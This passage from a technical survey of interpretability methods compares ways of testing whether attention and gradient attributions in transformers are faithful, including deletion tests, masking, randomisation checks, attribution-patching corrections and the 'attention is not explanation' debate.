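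Maka and colleagues also trained selected heads to attend more to the chosen relation, instead of forcing them to. For one head, training raised pronoun accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.8 from forcing. For another, it raised accuracy by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.6 from forcing. General translation quality hardly changed in either case.

### Deletion, insertion, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

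Tests on the input are more common because they work for any attribution that ends in one score per token or image patch. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring parts first and tracks the model's confidence. If the scores are faithful, confidence should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the confidence curve. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so faithful scores should give a large area. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting attributions, credits both curves to Petsiuk and colleagues.

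Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the usual equivalents for text. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If deleting the highlighted words lowers this to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If the highlighted words alone give 0.85, the probability drops by only 0.05, so those words are nearly sufficient. The two measures can disagree when a review praises a film in two places and the heat map marks only one, because the marked words may be sufficient even though deleting them changes little.

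Passing a token-deletion test shows that the output depends on the highlighted tokens as a group. This is only indirect evidence about attention weights, because deleting a token changes attention throughout the model.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Arora and colleagues evaluated Matryoshka Attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which usually swaps a component's output for the one it produces on another input. When they set the outputs to zero instead, gradient methods that had done well with swapped outputs did much worse.

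In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. They also found that faithfulness correlation, one of the measures behind Šula's results on chest X-rays, did little to distinguish good methods from bad ones. For language models, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran their token-removal test first on mathematics problems and then on educational web text, and contribution weights did best on both.

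### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion is that a text with many words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the missing words mattered. Partly for this reason, Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights to keep the document vector from shrinking in a way it never did in training.

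One reply is to retrain the model on inputs with the supposedly important tokens removed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) points out that retraining takes a lot of compute and produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. The procedure can also leak the correct label, presumably because the choice of tokens to mask depends on that label.

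Their own solution is to fine-tune the model on masked text as well as intact text. They leave half of each batch intact and, in each text of the other half, mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%. They tested this on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with 16 datasets. Accuracy on intact text did not fall. With every token masked, ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models trained with masking did about as well as that guess. A statistical test on the models' internal vectors also found that masked inputs were generally not unusual for the models trained with masking.

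Madsen and colleagues then masked tokens in order of importance, recomputing the importance scores as they went, and compared the fall in performance with the fall from masking tokens at random. Their measure is the area between the two performance curves, in per cent, and it is negative when the method did worse than random masking.

| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | bAbI-2 (synthetic questions) |
|---|---|---|
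| Gradient length | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Search for the most damaging masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

On SST-2, gradient times input did worse than random masking, while integrated gradients did well. All these gradients are taken with respect to the input, so the table is only suggestive evidence about gradient times attention, which relies on the same local approximation. The two methods based on masking have an advantage because the test also uses masking, and the search optimises the test score directly.

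The approach requires control over fine-tuning, so researchers cannot use it to check a model that someone else has already trained and deployed. Madsen and colleagues developed it for models that learn to fill in masked words, and expect masking to be harder to add to models that generate text from left to right.

### Unequal amounts of retained information

Treating each token's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability also makes deletion gentler. Soft sufficiency keeps a token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities, so high-scoring tokens are more likely to be zeroed. Both measures compare the resulting shift in the model's next-token probabilities with the shift from zeroing the whole input.

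In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in this design. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, regardless of how well it ranks the tokens. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and gradient length kept 21. The random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while the best of the six established methods got 0.089.

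Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.36. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

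They also propose a method of their own, Grad-ELLM. In the notation used here, its score for a token in one layer is

max(0, λ_j u_j)

where λ_j is the product of query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is gradient times attention without the negative values, except that λ_j replaces the softmax weight to avoid putting nearly everything on a few tokens. The results are therefore about as close as published work comes to testing gradient times attention on recent language models.

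Grad-ELLM had the best average corrected comprehensiveness on Llama, at 0.919, against 0.887 for the next best method, 0.779 for random scores and 0.768 for attention weights. But most of its lead over random scores came from one dataset, BoolQ, where the values were far larger than on the other four. On those four, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.550 and attention weights 0.567. On Mistral-7B, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.520 and random scores 0.499. No method was clearly best on corrected sufficiency, where Grad-ELLM was slightly behind attention weights on both models.

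In Huang and Chan's example curves, methods beat random scores only when π was above about a half. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that zeroed embeddings are still unnatural inputs, so their correction does not answer the previous objection.

Because of this flaw, part of HETA's very large lead in Soft-NC, the uncorrected form of soft comprehensiveness, could come from the average size of its scores.

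### What a breast MRI study found about the tests

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They hid image patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, stopped the model from attending to it. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout applies rollout to gradient-weighted attention, and Grad-CAM weights the model's final image features by their gradients.

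| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009. The "black" value was outside the range of pixel values in any test image, so confidence presumably dropped sharply whichever patches were hidden. Attention masking separates the methods far better, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled choice. It also avoids unnatural pixel values, although the model still has to classify an incomplete image.

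They emphasise that the ranking of methods depends on how patches are hidden. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, whose confidence intervals overlap in every column. Switching from deletion to insertion has a clearer effect. With attention masking, Grad-SAM easily beat a random order on deletion, but on insertion it scored 0.525 against 0.505 for the random order, and the intervals again overlapped.

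Poolpol and colleagues also tested how much gradient methods benefit from using the class being explained. When they averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, gradient attention rollout worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, close to last-layer attention (0.407) and ordinary rollout (0.413), neither of which uses the class. This suggests that the advantage of gradients comes largely from information about the class, though the averaging may have damaged the maps in other ways. Using the class is arguably a strength, because an explanation of a "malignant" prediction should differ from one for "benign". But it complicates comparisons such as the one between GAE and rollout on ImageNet, because only GAE uses the class.

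The study tested only 116 scans, and its model classified 57% of them correctly. It also reports two values for GMAR's deletion score under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445, without explaining the difference.

### Randomising the model

An attribution should depend on what the model has learned. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two checks for this that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The first replaces a trained model's parameters with random or shuffled values, and the second trains the model on shuffled labels. Both should change the heat maps substantially. The heat maps from guided backpropagation did not change substantially, even though the method had scored well on other measures.

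Passing these checks proves little, however, because a method that turned the parameters into random noise would also pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses parameter randomisation only alongside other tests.

Whether a method appears to fail a randomisation test can depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which develops a compact image transformer with built-in explanations, randomised all the parameters and compared the maps before and after. For gradient attention rollout, the cosine similarity stayed close to 1, which suggests a failure, but the ranking of the patches changed. The model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963, yet its top 10% of patches overlapped with the original top 10% no more than expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for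 smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 although they rank the two patches in opposite orders.

The reverse check rewrites a model so that its parameters change but its outputs do not. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies this check to parameter gradients and tests whether conclusions such as which parameters to prune stay the same. The gradient at an attention weight passes automatically. Doubling a head's value vectors v_j and halving its output matrix halves g, so u_j = g · v_j does not change. Meta-gradients are not guaranteed to pass, because they are computed through a parameter update, and the effect of a gradient-descent step depends on how the parameters are scaled. SMaT could therefore choose different head coefficients for two students that initially compute the same function.

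### Tasks with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most predictions, but researchers can build tasks where it is known. Madsen and colleagues review two ways to do this. One uses purely synthetic problems. The other plants an artificial clue in real data so that a model learns to rely on it, and a faithful attribution should highlight that clue. Researchers can then compare the scores directly with the known explanation, without deleting anything.

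The usual objection to testing with planted clues is that a method that succeeds there may fail elsewhere. Work with planted clues found that the same attribution method can be faithful for one model and task but not for another, and a planted clue is probably easier to find than evidence spread through a paragraph. Failure is more informative, since a method that misses an obvious clue is unlikely to do better on subtle ones. But the experimenter still has to confirm that the model uses the clue before counting a miss against the method.

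### Which tests meta-gradient methods have faced

SMaT has passed a student test, which measures simulability, and done fairly well against human highlights, which measure plausibility. Nobody appears to have published a deletion, sufficiency or randomisation test of its heat maps, or to have removed the heads it weights most heavily to test whether the teacher's predictions depend on them. No newer method seems to score attention with a true meta-gradient. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* describes a human version of the student test, in which people predict a model's output first without an explanation and then with one. SMaT's developers did not run that version.

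Other work under the same name has been tested in other ways. Meta-saliency made image maps more specific to the class but did less well when its developers randomised the model. MAGIC passed the most demanding test, retraining without part of the data, but it scores training examples rather than attention.

Deutch and colleagues ran a comparison with an untrained model, which is close to a randomisation test. The value vectors that Dai and colleagues call meta-gradients did poorly in it. A second baseline, which kept only the trained embeddings and normalisation layers, gave much the same result.

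## Why the gradient can misjudge an attention weight

The derivative u_j can mislead when it is used to estimate the effect of a large change, such as removing a token or a head. Researchers have traced the errors to the softmax, to layer normalisation, and to the way different routes through the model combine.

Some of these problems affect the gradient at the attention score, before the softmax, but not the gradient at the attention weight in the same head. They still matter for attention weights in a deep model, because an early weight often influences the prediction by changing the queries and keys of later layers. If the gradient nearly vanishes at those later scores, it understates the early weight's influence.

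### Saturation

Suppose a head has two tokens, with attention weights A = (0.99, 0.01), u = (1, 0) and a linear readout, so the prediction is 0.99. Masking token 1 lowers the prediction to 0, but the gradient with respect to its score is only 0.99 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0099, which wrongly suggests that the token hardly matters. The gradient is small because the softmax is nearly flat at this point, so the prediction barely changes unless the score changes a lot. Gradient times attention avoids this problem by differentiating with respect to the attention weight instead of the score, and gives 0.99, which matches the drop from masking.

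Saturation is a problem for attribution patching, a widely used shortcut for finding the parts of a model that matter. The original method, activation patching, is slower. It replaces one part's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt and reruns the model. For example, one prompt might ask which country Barcelona is in, and the other might ask about Beijing. This takes one run per part, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla produces 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching instead multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient with respect to that activation, which covers every part with two forward passes and one backward pass.

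In the example, the scores could be 4.6 and 0. If a new key lowers token 1's score to 0, the attention becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the prediction falls by 0.49. Attribution patching estimates a fall of 4.6 × 0.0099, or about 0.05. It can also overestimate a change. When both scores are 0, the slope is 0.25, so it estimates that raising token 1's score to 4.6 adds 1.15 to the prediction, but the true rise is 0.49.

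Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, propose a simple correction for queries and keys, which computes the new attention weights exactly and multiplies each weight's change by the gradient at that weight. In the example, this gives −0.49 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 = −0.49, the right answer. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, many of the parts that attribution patching had missed were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention a lot. The correction accounted for most of the improvement for attention.

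The corrected gradient still treats everything after the attention weights as linear, including the softmaxes in later layers. Kramár and colleagues judged their estimates only by rank, since they expect users to check the top candidates with real patching. Their results therefore support using the corrected gradient to choose what to test, but not to measure how much a part contributes.

### Self-repair inside the softmax

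With scores of 5, 5 and 0 and u = (1, 1, 0), the first two tokens each get 49.8% of the attention, and the prediction is 0.9966. Masking either one shifts nearly all of its attention to the other, so the prediction only falls to 0.9933. Masking both lowers it to 0. The score gradient for each token is 0.0017, which, like the single ablations, suggests that neither token matters much. A gradient can therefore match single ablations closely and still misrepresent what the head depends on.

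Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, identify this as a form of self-repair. They write the score gradient as

∂f/∂s_j = A_j Σ_k A_k (u_j − u_k)

which equals A_j (u_j − ū). If all the tokens with substantial attention have the same u, their differences vanish, and only the terms for tokens with little attention remain. Gradient times attention avoids this and gives the two tokens 0.498 each, which adds up to the effect of masking both.

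To measure how common the problem is, Edin and colleagues examined the top 1% of attention weights ranked by gradient times attention. They counted a case of self-repair if at least two tokens in the row had more than 1% of the attention and all such tokens had nearly equal u. Every input contained such cases, on average 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had more effect than the two separate ablations combined. The selection rule almost guarantees this, so the count is more informative, although it depends on the thresholds.

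Their fix changes only the backward pass. It flattens the attention by dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputing the softmax before taking its derivative. In the example, the weights become 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and each of the first two score gradients rises to 0.019, or half that if the derivative includes the factor of 1/2 from the temperature. Lowering both scores from 5 to 0 would reduce the prediction by 0.33, but the ordinary gradients predict a fall of 0.02, and the adjusted ones at most 0.19.

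The adjusted gradient is no longer the derivative of the model's output. It also assumes that any change upstream will affect all the interacting scores together, which Edin and colleagues call naive. They compare the problem to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner. Stopping one soldier would not save the prisoner, but it would be odd to conclude that both soldiers are innocent. However, the small gradient is correct if the question is what would happen when only one score changes.

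### Heads that back each other up

Redundancy can also span whole heads. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to sort or reverse lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than they had trained on. Each model had four layers, each with four heads and a feed-forward network, for a total of 20 components. Ye ranked the components once by the size of the loss gradient at their parameters, and once by how much accuracy fell when Ye replaced a component's output with its average.

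The rank correlation between the gradient and ablation rankings averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and one of the ten sorting models had a correlation of −0.18. In sorting, gradients overvalued the second layer and undervalued the last. Across the ten models, 21 of the 40 heads in the second layer ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and 17 of the 40 in the last layer ranked at least six places lower.

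Removing one overvalued component from a sorting model lowered its accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing these components together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from single removals, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss from only one component. Adding the average losses for just two components gives an expected loss of 6.2 points, so the true ratio is about seven at most.

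Even so, the result partly supports the gradient's estimates. The overvalued components matter a great deal as a group, though they looked dispensable when ablated one at a time. In sorting, removing the two most overvalued components lowered performance by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most undervalued. Reversal fits Ye's interpretation better, with losses of 10.1 points for the overvalued pair and 36.4 for the undervalued pair.

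The study gives only indirect evidence about attention weights. It uses the magnitudes of gradients for the value and output matrices and does not multiply them by anything. These magnitudes measure sensitivity, so a poor match with the effect of removal is less surprising than it would be for gradient times attention.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers regularly rescale their vectors with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The size of each part of the residual stream after normalisation therefore depends on the other parts. If one head's output shrinks, the standard deviation usually shrinks too, and the other parts grow.

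A simplified version of layer normalisation skips subtracting the mean and just divides the vector by its length. Suppose head A adds (3, 0) to the residual stream and head B adds (0, 4). Their sum, (3, 4), has length 5, so normalisation gives (0.6, 0.8). If the prediction is the first entry, it equals 0.6.

| Part | Gradient times input | The same with the divisor held constant | Fall in the prediction if removed |
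|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Head B | −0.384 | 0 | −0.4 |

The ordinary scores add up to 0 instead of 0.6 because stretching the whole vector leaves the normalised result unchanged, so the slope in that direction is zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that passing gradient times input back through layer normalisation multiplies the total by ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total remains.

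They fix this by treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, this corrects head A's score but erases head B's, even though removing head B would raise the prediction by 0.4. The ordinary gradient gave head B nearly the right score. Freezing the divisor therefore helps show which parts supply the evidence for a prediction, but it hides the parts that only scale down the others.

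The repair seems to help a lot in practice. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) changed the backward pass of image transformers in several places, including attention and layer normalisation, and scored the resulting maps on a deletion test where higher is better. On EVA2-S, the full set of changes raised one method's score from 48.0 to 71.7. The score was only 49.9 without the change to layer normalisation, but 61.2 when the change to attention was left out too, so repairing attention without also repairing layer normalisation can lower the score.

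### Cancellation between paths

A head can affect the prediction directly, by adding to the residual stream, and indirectly, through the later layers that read from it. If these effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can be large relative to their sum. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. Overstating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01, and overstating it by 12% gives the wrong sign. This may help explain why Maka and colleagues saw gradients change sign in individual translation examples.

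Kramár and colleagues address cancellation with GradDrop, the other half of AtP\*. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. A component whose effects nearly cancel will therefore score highly if one of the passes blocks one of the cancelling routes.

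GradDrop requires a backward pass for each layer, or about half that computation with some reuse, and its scores don't show the sign of an effect. It also gives a high score to a part whose effects really do cancel, so further patching would be needed to catch these cases. The evidence that cancellation caused the original misses is mixed. Of the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict, but the third had no direct effect at all. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because which effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt.

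### How much GIM's corrections help

Edin and colleagues combine their temperature adjustment with two existing corrections in a method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). The first freezes the divisor in layer normalisation. The second corrects double counting in products. If Q = 4X and K = 5X, then at X = 3 the product QK is 180, but gradient times input gives 360 because it credits X once through Q and once through K. GIM halves the gradient at each such product, including that of attention weights and value vectors, where a method that passes credit back to both would otherwise count the link twice. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is a crude correction when a part of the model feeds mostly into one side of the product.

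They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, this time ranking the connections between components. GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary gradients. Three combinations of model and task also had scores from ablating each connection separately. GIM scored slightly lower than ablation on one (2.24 against 2.30) but much higher on the other two (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85). A gradient designed to depart from single ablations can therefore find better sets of connections than single ablations do. However, on a companion measure of how closely the full model's behaviour is preserved, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients.

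Another test scored input tokens with GIM's corrections removed one at a time. The table averages the results over five language models and six datasets.

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the frozen divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

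The new part of the method, the correction for self-repair, contributes the least. On one of the five models, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing it improved both measures on most datasets. Attention self-repair may be common but not a major source of error in token scores. Edin and colleagues did not test removing the correction on the benchmark for connections, where it might matter more.

GIM is poor at estimating the effect of changing a single head. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested it against activation patching of single heads and found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On a task where GPT-2 must supply the right name, GIM's error for the five most important heads was 55% of the range of true effects, compared with 18% for attribution patching. This is consistent with the benchmark results, because GIM estimates the effect of changing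 several scores together.

### Freezing attention or splitting its credit

Ali and colleagues found that attention heads also break the rule that scores should add up to the output. A token affects a head's result through both its value vector and the attention weights, and gradient times input counts both. They fix this by treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass, like the divisor in layer normalisation. This takes a couple of small code changes and usually makes the backward pass faster.

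Freezing the attention weights avoids saturation and self-repair, since no gradient passes through the softmax. But it gives no credit to the queries and keys, so a token that matters only because it draws attention away from others would score zero. We can still compute u_j = g · v_j at each attention weight, but g then includes only effects through the value vectors in later layers, not effects on where those layers attend.

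LibraGrad freezes attention in the same way, and Mehri and colleagues applied it to GAE, which needs the gradient at each attention weight. This is the closest available test of whether a repaired backward pass improves such gradients. On six image transformers, GAE's average deletion score rose from 48.7 to 51.5, and its agreement with object outlines rose from 56.4 to 64.0. FullGrad+, which sums gradient times input over all layers and includes the bias terms, gained far more, with its deletion score rising from 40.6 to 64.2 over seven models. Mehri and colleagues conclude that methods designed for attention may be unnecessary once the gradients are corrected. That seems fair for image heat maps, but a map of image patches cannot replace a score for each attention weight.

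AttnLRP, the method that Baniecki and colleagues built on, keeps the path through the attention weights. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its rules. At a product, half of the credit goes to each factor. At the softmax, each attention score receives

R(s_k) = s_k (R(A_k) − A_k Σ_j R(A_j))

where R is the credit assigned to each quantity. If the credit of each attention weight is its gradient times attention, this equals the score multiplied by the score gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the rule in the same way, from gradient times input. It follows that AttnLRP does not repair saturation or self-repair. In the saturated example, token 1's score would receive about 0.05, before any halving, although masking the token removes 0.99.

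The rule also depends on where zero lies on the scale of scores. Subtracting 4.6 from both scores in that example doesn't change the attention weights, but it moves the 0.05 from token 1 to token 2. You et al. prove that the credits for a product similarly depend on how its factors are grouped. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2, 3 and 4, their product is 24. Computing it as (x₁x₂)x₃ gives them credits of 6, 6 and 12, while x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6.

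They also compared AttnLRP with Ali and colleagues' frozen-attention approach on BERT, using the effect of masking one token at a time as the standard. On short film reviews from SST, the correlations with that standard were 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for frozen attention. On the longer IMDB reviews, they were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. The benefit of freezing on SST came mostly from the middle and later layers.

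The SST result is less decisive than it looks, because masking single tokens is itself an unreliable test when tokens are redundant. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively, AttnLRP was slightly better on SST and slightly worse on IMDB. Mehri and colleagues found AttnLRP ahead in deletion tests on images, 44.9 to 39.8. Neither approach is clearly better across these tests.

### Curvature in the rest of the model

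Corrections at the softmax or layer normalisation leave open what happens further along. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds. If δ is the change in an activation and H is the Hessian of the output with respect to that activation, then

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Adding this term to the estimate requires one Hessian-vector product per part. For large changes, δ is divided into several steps, and each step is corrected. The table gives the error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

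| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, supplying a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supplying a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, supplying a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The method works very well on some tasks but hardly at all on factual recall. This failure is strange because the estimate should converge on the exact effect with enough steps. Either the output changes very unevenly along the way, or the estimate and the measurement refer to slightly different changes. On Pythia, a single correction more than doubled the error because the changes in activation were too large for a second-order estimate. The second-order term also helps only a little with saturation. When token 1's score falls from 4.6 to 0 in the earlier example, the term raises the predicted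 fall from 0.05 to 0.15, still far below the actual fall of 0.49.

Zhang and Wang say that local repairs such as AtP\* are incomplete because correcting the softmax leaves later errors in place. Their main evidence is that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the individual unit, with almost no correlation between the two. But these units were neurons in feed-forward networks, and the accuracy comparison did not include AtP\*. The argument is sound, but the experiment does not show how large the later errors are.

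Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score for each estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while activation patching ranked it 7th. That head's reliability score was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with scores above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

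Another approach is to measure some effects exactly and use the errors to correct other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates for many parts of a model err in the same direction on a given prompt. They measure a small sample, then shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same compute on checking the largest estimates. For attention heads, they learned each head's typical error from earlier prompts on the same task. On factual completion, where second-order corrections had achieved little, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. However, this correction applies to a head's average over many prompts, and there are no earlier measurements from which to learn one for the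 weight between two particular tokens in a new text.

### Meta-gradients

No published experiment has measured how these problems affect meta-gradients on attention, so we have to reason from the formulas, where meta-gradients pass through the same kinds of layers as ordinary gradients.

Saturation should affect SMaT, because the teacher's heat map comes out of a softmax. If the map puts 0.99 of its weight on one token, the slope of that weight with respect to the token's score is 0.0099, against 0.25 for an even split between two tokens. SMaT takes many small steps and recomputes the meta-gradient each time, so saturation would probably slow its training more than bias the result. An attribution computed by multiplying the meta-gradient by the distance to zero would have the full error.

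Redundancy among heads is probably the more serious problem. Sparsemax passes back only the difference between each active head's gradient and the average over active heads, much as the softmax does with u_j and ū. If several heads are equally useful for training the student, none of their coefficients moves, and which of them drop out may depend on noise. A coefficient of zero would then be weak evidence that the head's map wasn't useful.

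Layer normalisation should distort SMaT's meta-gradient less, since it mainly causes distortion when a gradient is multiplied by the vector itself, which SMaT does not do. Cancellation could matter because the meta-gradient sums positive and negative terms over all the student's parameters, making it easier for truncation to reverse its sign. Meta-saliency is in practice an ordinary gradient and has all the same problems.

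Repairs such as GIM's modified backward pass are hard to apply to SMaT, which needs the true gradient of the outer loss to improve its coefficients. Following a modified gradient could make the student worse. Researchers could check the meta-gradient directly by retraining the student with one head's coefficient set to zero and comparing the change in loss with the predicted change. This would be practical with 48 heads and a small student, but nobody appears to have published it.

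## When different attention weights give the same prediction

Even an exact score for an attention weight may explain little if the model would have made the same prediction with very different weights. Jain and Wallace (2019) used this point to argue against attention heat maps in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true in their experiments.

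### The case against attention

Most of their models had the same basic design as Serrano and Smith's recurrent classifiers, with one attention head between the encoder and the final layer. The tasks included classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace first compared each word's attention weight with the size of the prediction's gradient with respect to that word, holding the attention weights fixed, and with the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They used Kendall's rank correlation, where 0.4 means that two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs. Across datasets and classes, average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion. In simpler models that encoded each word separately, the correlation with the gradient was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84.

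The encoder probably explains this contrast. If the model encodes each word separately, the gradient at a word is its attention weight multiplied by another factor, so the two are almost guaranteed to correlate somewhat. A recurrent encoder mixes the words, so the gradient at each one depends on many attention weights. The low correlations are therefore good evidence against reading a heat map as a list of important words, but weaker evidence about which vectors the head uses. These correlations also don't test gradient times attention, because Jain and Wallace took gradients with respect to the input words, not the attention weights.

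They acknowledge that gradients are not a gold standard and that unimportant words may add noise to the rankings. But on nearly every dataset, the gradient and deletion scores agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

Next, they changed the attention weights while keeping the encoder's vectors fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output little, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap at all. Many of the alternatives came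 close to this maximum.

In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the model's output was essentially the same, 0.01. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where changing the attention changed the prediction, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

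### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute what the alternative weights prove. They first question whether these weights count as alternatives, because Jain and Wallace set them by hand, whereas a model computes them with parameters it learned together with all its others. The search also had a lot of freedom. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Jain and Wallace concede that such weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention mechanism.

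A fairer test, according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, is whether one can train a whole model that makes the same predictions with different attention. They trained such adversarial models with the loss

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where both differences are from the original model and λ sets how much the second one counts. The table gives results for λ = 0.001. All rows except the third are F1 scores. In the last three rows, a simple model that sees each word without its context has to use attention weights from elsewhere.

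| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Adversarial model | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Difference in attention (maximum 0.69) | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Model trained with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, original weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
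| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |

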